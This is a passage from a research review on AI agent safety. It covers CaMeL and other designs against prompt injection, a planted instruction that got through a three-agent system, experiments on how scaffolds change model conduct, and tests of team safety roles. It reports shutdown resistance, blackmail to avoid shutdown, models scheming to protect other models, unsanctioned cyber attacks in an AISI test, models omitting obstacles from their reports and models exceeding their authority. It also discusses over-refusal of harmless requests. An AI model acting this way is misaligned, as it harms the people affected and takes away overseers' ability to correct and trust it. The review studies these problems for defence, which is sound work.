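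*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to break this connection. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an agent that has to find Bob's address in a team's messages and tell him that a meeting is at three.

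The *privileged model* receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It uses these to write a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address, and sends the text to that address. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the messages, which the privileged model never receives, in a variable and passes them to the *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can only return an address. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and a value calculated from others inherits their tags. Before each tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

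Suppose an attacker posts a message telling the agent to remove every user from the channel. The message reaches only the quarantined model, which can't remove anyone, and the program has no step that removes users. The user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of tool calls the system can make, a property that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call *control-flow integrity* in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. For example, the program might send one message if the meeting is going ahead and another if it is cancelled.

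An attacker can still change the data. If the attacker's message gives a false address for Bob, the program will run exactly as written and send the text to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by blocking messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. In this example, though, it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same source.

CaMeL protects the user against outsiders if the interpreter works correctly, but it offers much less protection against the privileged model. If that model had goals of its own, it could write a harmful program at the start, and only the policies could block the harmful steps.

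Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, along with attacks on them. An agent with no defence solved 84 per cent, and CaMeL with a stricter policy solved 67 per cent. One reason CaMeL solves fewer tasks is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before the tool has produced any, so developers need to document the format of every output in advance. An agent of this kind also can't look at the first results and change its approach, as ordinary coding agents do.

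### Giving up generality

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat CaMeL as one of several ways to build an agent that can resist prompt injection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they look for agents that do less. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, which differ in how much influence planted text can still have.

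| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before it receives any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
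| Dual model, or code then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model handles outside text only as named variables | Change the value of a variable |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect which query runs, but not the wording of the reply |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among some files and send them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files. Some tasks are harder to divide this way. For example, an agent that writes one database query and a chart in advance can answer many questions, but it can't judge whether the results are sufficient and run another query.

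### Protected agents that pass on an attack

These designs mostly assume a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the protection still works when agents delegate work to each other. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database of applicants contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

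The first agent retrieved the data and the second, the coordinator, had it summarised. Both behaved correctly, and neither agent's privileged model saw the planted text. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. Because CaMeL treats requests as trusted, the third agent's privileged model received the planted instruction as if a user had written it, and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

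Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any system with a tool that returns untrusted data and at least two agents that can freely pass results to each other, some request will let that data determine an agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting.

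| Successful attacks | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so its row in the table is no evidence that CaMeL helps. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that, in a large test, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded against every frontier model. A model's record against known attacks is evidence about its dispositions, while the interpreter's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

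On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to lose less from the restrictions, though the trend wasn't perfectly consistent across the five models.

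### A simulated town with rules in code

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied agents that belong to different owners, none of whom can rely on the others' guardrails. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where ten agents running on a Grok model had all died within four days. Their version also had ten Grok agents and ran for two or three simulated days. The agents had 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

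In the strictest setting, software blocked every use of those four tools. In other settings, it allowed crimes up to a quota, or allowed all crimes and punished the offender if another agent reported the crime and the report was proven. The table gives totals for five runs of each setting in the second of four studies.

| | Crimes | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 0 |
| Punishment, with uncertain proof | 267 | 17 |
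| Punishment, with certain proof from a signed record | 260 | 11 |
| Crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row was inevitable, since a blocked call can't take effect. The failure of punishment is more informative. Victims rarely reported crimes, partly because they had to go to the police station to do so. In the next study they could report from anywhere, and there were 118 crimes when proof was certain and 154 when it was uncertain. But agents that had been punished typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. One agent, Anchor, committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the second study. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Punishment could work only by changing what Anchor chose to do, while blocking the tools worked whatever it chose.

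Blocking some actions can shift behaviour to others. In one run with quotas, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Agents could also die in a town without crime. In one run of the first study with all four tools blocked, all but three agents ran out of energy and died.

The last study examined whether it matters who controls the code. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and had one of them run the checks for all three. When they programmed that organisation to cheat, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and all 55 of its false reports got innocent agents punished. When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. Central checks worked just as well when the organisation running them was honest, so the result matters mainly for agents whose owners don't trust each other.

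Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The agents had no way to attack the checking software, so the experiment doesn't show how secure that software is.

### What hard limits leave open

A hard limit restricts the means an agent can use, but not what it is trying to achieve. An agent that isn't permitted to delete customer records but can edit them may still be able to overwrite them with blanks. Whoever writes the permissions has to anticipate both actions, while a model that understood and accepted the purpose of the restriction would avoid both without a second rule.

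Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that may use only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Text planted by an attacker could make the agent find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Each command is ordinary, so checking them one at a time misses the problem. Similarly, a guardrail can miss a risk that builds up over twenty small steps.

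CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, partly addresses this by checking the whole program before any of it runs. It translates the program into a map of every path execution could take, and standard verification software searches the map for paths that break a rule. A rule might require a security team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path lacks this approval, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. Rules can also require an action, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. The method may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops, and it can detect a harmful combination only if somebody has written a rule against it.

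Messages to people are harder still to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email assistant under an attacker's influence could ask a colleague of the user to do something the colleague is permitted to do but the assistant is not, such as approving a security-sensitive action or ignoring an alert. Limiting the assistant to addresses inside the company would stop it from sending data to outsiders, but it could still make these requests. Similarly, the agents in the simulated town could insult or mislead each other with permitted messages, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how often they did. Oracles have long raised the same problem, because a system that can only produce text can still act through the people who read it.

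Limits make an agent less useful, but the usual reply is that they needn't be permanent. SaaStr recommends that companies start agents with minimal permissions and extend them as the agents prove reliable. This is sensible, but a good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each night would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going 300 nights without one. A record from the test database also doesn't show how the agent will behave with live data, where its permissions and the consequences are different.

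The reply is more convincing when the company can undo the actions that each new permission allows. With Railway's 48-hour delay, for instance, a company could let an agent delete volumes and learn from its mistakes before they became permanent. It couldn't do the same with emails, because it can't take back an email that somebody has already read.

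## Experiments that compare the scaffold with the model's own dispositions

An agent's tendencies may come from the model's training or from the scaffold, which is the software and instructions around the model. Researchers can separate the two by running every model in every scaffold, which statisticians call a crossed design.

### The model, the scaffold and the pairing

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used this design on six models. One part of the experiment measured *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The table shows how often two of the models resisted it when answering directly and when answering through map-reduce, a scaffold that splits each question into smaller ones.

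| Answers that resisted agreeing | Direct | Map-reduce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 30.0% | 31.0% | |

On average, Opus scored 20 points higher than Llama, which is the effect of the model. The scaffold raised scores by only 1 point on average, because it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. The two effects differ by 35.6 points, so the average is almost no help in predicting what this scaffold will do to a particular model.

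If an agent's conduct came entirely from its model's dispositions, the model would score the same in every scaffold. If the scaffold instead picked actions using a neutral predictor, replacing the predictor with an equally accurate one should change nothing, while changing the scaffold's goal could change every action.

### Six models in four configurations

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models from different developers: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model could reason and use simple tools for up to five rounds. In the second, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model divided the question, further calls to the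 same model ("workers") answered the parts separately, and a last call combined their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 about common misconceptions. The third combines 375 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, with 125 requests that a model should refuse. The fourth is the set of 500 sycophancy questions. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and scored 60,112 answers, after excluding 2,696 for reasons such as being empty or coming from the wrong version of a model.

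| | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with a critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
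| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. Gemini's scores look better than they should because they leave out the sycophancy questions, on which every other model did badly. Across all the models, ReAct and the critic changed scores by less than 2 points, which Gringras had set in advance as the smallest effect that might matter. Map-reduce produced about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions, with a plausible range of 6.4 to 8.1 points lost.

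The averages over benchmarks also hide effects in opposite directions.

| Change from direct answers, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Requests to accept or refuse | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

A model's score can fall without its conduct getting worse. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that gives the answer, while others come with a passage that leaves it open, and the right reply is that nobody can tell. With a critic, the models did slightly better on the open questions, but their accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. Similarly, the score on the requests can rise even when models handle some of them worse. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37.1 per cent, down from 57.1), but Llama also refused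 fewer of the dangerous ones (83.2 per cent, down from 94.4).

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation between individual answers each factor explains. The benchmark explained 15.1 per cent, the model 1.5, the scaffold 0.5 and the pairing of model and scaffold 0.5. Most of the rest was variation within each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Of the variation explained by the model, the scaffold and their pairing, the model accounts for about 60 per cent and the other two for about 20 per cent each. For success on coding tasks, Bulut's shares were 81 per cent for the model, 14 for the scaffold and 5 for the pairing. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but the pairing seems to matter more for conduct than for ability.

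A scaffold with a small average effect can still have a large effect on one system. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations. Gringras therefore advises against giving a model one overall safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score for ranking models was 0.25, where 1 is perfectly reliable, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88.

### How much the test format explains

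Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to leave the answer options out of the workers' prompts. In a sample of 150 runs, the options appeared in 75 of the prompts that the scaffold had to divide, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and the last call had to match their answers to the options.

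To find out how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to the workers and repeated 200 of the bias and misconception questions with five models. This recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Opus, 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 per cent for Mistral and 40 per cent for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. In a smaller test with DeepSeek, a commercial framework's version of map-reduce, which shows workers the original question, lost 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from missing information, which an engineer could restore without changing the model's dispositions.

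The format of a question also affects scores when no scaffold divides it. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions, both with and without answer options.

| Safe or correct answers | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

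Two of the three safety gaps are smaller than the pooled effect of map-reduce, but the sycophancy gap is more than twice the size of that effect. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap may come from the difference in marking. Models scored higher on the safety questions without the answer options, so removing the options can't by itself explain why map-reduce did badly. Switching formats partway through is probably the cause.

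Another of Gringras's experiments kept the structure of the scaffold fixed and changed only its wording. Every version made the same four calls to the model, but some included increasingly aggressive instructions to check the answer for bias. A minimal version changed scores on BBQ by less than 4 points. The most aggressive version lowered scores for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral), largely because the models began to answer "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. A similar check for misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA for all six, by up to 18.7 points. For these tasks, the scaffold's instructions affected scores more than its number of steps did.

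Wording may also help explain why map-reduce moved Opus and Llama in opposite directions on sycophancy. The sycophancy questions describe the user, often including political views. When Opus divided a question, it included the user's politics, values or opinions in the smaller questions half the time, and Llama did so about a quarter of the time. Opus resisted agreeing in 46 per cent of cases without such details and 19 per cent of cases with them, and Llama in 36 and 12 per cent. This analysis was exploratory, and agreement may have been harder to resist on the questions where the details reappeared. If this explanation is right, the scaffold only let the model write its own prompts, and the details the model put in them made its later answers worse.

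These results concern answers to questions much more than actions. The ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. None of these tools could send an email or delete a file, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies here too. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, so small design choices may suit that model. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

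### When the agent's design seems to matter more than its model

Gringras cites two studies in which the scaffold had a larger effect. In one, Rosser and Foerster used an automated search to find safer multi-agent scaffolds, and Gringras reports that the search improved safety by 79.4 per cent. Because the search selects the best of many designs, this result is evidence of how much a good scaffold can improve safety, but not of how much ordinary scaffolds differ.

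In the other study, *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, to agents that control a simulated household robot. They ran nine agent designs with several language models and concluded that the design affects safety more than the model does. On average, agents refused or deliberately failed explicit hazardous tasks at rates that differed by less than 3 percentage points between GPT-4 and three open models.

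But nearly all of these systems were unsafe, so the models could not differ much. When given explicit instructions such as "break the vase", the most cautious design refused only 10 per cent of hazardous tasks with GPT-4, and most designs refused none. The models are also old, and the prompts were deliberately written without any mention of safety.

Some designs looked safer because they were less able. With GPT-4, CoELA carried out 16 per cent of the explicit hazardous tasks, compared with 60 per cent for Lota-Bench, but CoELA also left 96 per cent of the longest tasks unfinished. Yin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each agent's success on hazardous tasks with its success on equally complicated safe ones. For example, ProgPrompt completed 69 per cent of the safe tasks and 51 per cent of the hazardous ones. They count the 18-point difference as deliberate failure and add the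 7 per cent it refused, so by their count it avoided about 25 per cent of the hazardous tasks on purpose. The correction assumes that an agent's caution and its planning ability are independent.

Tasks with vaguer instructions provide better evidence that the design influences behaviour. When the instruction was as general as "causing harm to property", GPT-4 refused 63 per cent of the time in a design called LLM-Planner, 48 per cent in ReAct and never in Lota-Bench. The model plainly had some tendency to refuse, but the design determined whether that tendency had any effect. Yin and colleagues also added a filter, built on GPT-4, that inspected each planned step. It blocked some hazardous actions, but it rejected many safe tasks and hardly helped with longer tasks.

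### Who is responsible for safety in a team

Scaffolds can also divide a job, and the responsibility for it, among several copies of a model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent used the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's models. In the main arrangement, one agent managed the project and gave a separate part of the program to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

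In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

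(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one they gave up. Teams caught fewer cases than a single agent did, by about 59 points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a different task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's conduct on its own nor its conduct in one team therefore predicted its conduct in another team.

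Srinivasan and colleagues then tried other ways of organizing the coders. Having the coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coder to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system. It worked better when the manager appointed a *safety lead*, one coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had authority to change anyone's code. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone.

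To find out why, the researchers used another model to check from the records of each run whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The table gives the average advantage over the ordinary team before and after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

| Additional sepsis cases caught, in points | Overall | After adjustment |
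|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Adjusting for the three behaviours removes most of the advantage of both the single agent and the safety lead. This suggests that the ordinary team did worse because no agent checked the whole program or took responsibility for repairing it. The document seems to work differently, by making each coder more cautious. The adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled the behaviours directly, and the model that labelled the runs had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

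The measure also rewards caution without limit. A program that treated every patient would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by using the single agent as their standard, and they find that a safety lead brings a team back to roughly the choice the same model makes alone. The lead lets the model's existing concern for patients affect the team's choice, rather than adding a concern the model lacked, much as some of the robot designs let GPT-4's tendency to refuse take effect.

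OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) contains a simpler example. In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions, but users who run the same models in other software would need to add their own instructions.

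### Instructions that work on some models

Shutdown tests show how differently models can respond to the same added sentence. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

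The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they made clear that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, its rate was still 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

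Without the added instruction, the three models behaved much alike. Their high rates may largely reflect the prompt, which contained a task and no reason to put shutdown first. With the instruction added, the models behaved differently from one another, and since the rest of the set-up was the same, that difference comes from the models. Testing only one prompt or only one model would have missed it.

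Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about catastrophic risk from the result, because the task involved no serious harm, it was a single study, and most of the remaining problem lay with one model. A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that shutting down meant continuing to fetch the next problem. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them had the same effect. A general drive for self-preservation is therefore a poor explanation of the original behaviour, because news of a replacement should have strengthened it. The follow-up doesn't show how a model would behave if shutdown conflicted with something it had a stronger tendency to pursue.

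Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests (2025) added such a conflict. In one test, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Explicit prohibitions reduced blackmail in these tests but did not eliminate it. Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (April 2026) reported related behaviour in later research, in which models schemed and deceived to keep other models from being shut down.

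### An attack on real people, and the models that came later

Most of these scenarios are invented, but one set of tests affected real people. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The worst of these was an agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted by the maintainers of open-source software. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

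According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that configuration errors had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to deceive people.

AISI later replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 to examine why it had attacked. In one variation, the prompt stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young predicted this gap between models' answers to questionnaires and their conduct. The replay doesn't show that a direct prohibition would have failed, because the prompt only added a fact and left the model to draw the conclusion, whereas the instructions in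 the shutdown study told models what to do.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which points to a change in the models themselves. However, they also said more often that they were being tested. If a model holds back because it suspects a test, it may behave worse in ordinary use than in the replay.

OpenAI's models show a similar improvement. The company built a test, based on an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, to measure whether a model exceeds its authorised goal when a task is difficult or impossible. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its goal in 48 per cent of cases and its successor in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Outside limits don't explain the difference, so it is some of the clearest evidence that training changes a model's dispositions.

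The improvement was smaller when OpenAI compared the two models on a wider range of work, a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (2026). A developer that has just seen one kind of failure can train and test against it, so a score of zero on that failure is weak evidence about how often the model fails in other ways.

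### What these subjects leave untested

All of this evidence comes from models that developers had trained to be helpful and safe, in most cases partly with rewards. When a safety lead improves a team of Claude models, the sentence assigning that role may rely on habits from this training, and it might do nothing for a model without them. A model's resistance to shutdown may come from rewards for finishing tasks or from stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and changing the scaffold can't show which.

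The low rate of serious harm so far is also weak evidence for either good scaffolds or good dispositions. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Results from these models may therefore not apply to more capable successors, even if the scaffold and dispositions stay the same.

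A base model would be the closest thing to a pure predictor. Gringras tested only chat models, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only models that had completed alignment training. Marks and colleagues included a base model in their coin test, but the test involved no scaffold and no actions.

A more direct experiment would put a base model and the assistant trained from it into the same scaffolds, with the same goals and prohibitions. If the assistant exceeded its authority in every scaffold, but the base model did so only in those whose prompts invited it, later training would be the likely source of the problem. Base models often fail to write usable tool requests, so the researchers would also need matched harmless tasks, like those of Yin and colleagues, to avoid mistaking an inability to use the tools for restraint.

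Even that experiment would test only imitation, and many agents in a base model's training text lie or resist control. Testing LawZero's proposed arrangement would require a scaffold that scores the consequences of each action instead. The researchers could then reverse the scaffold's goal, as with "lower" and "higher" in the greenhouse, and check whether any of the model's probabilities changed.
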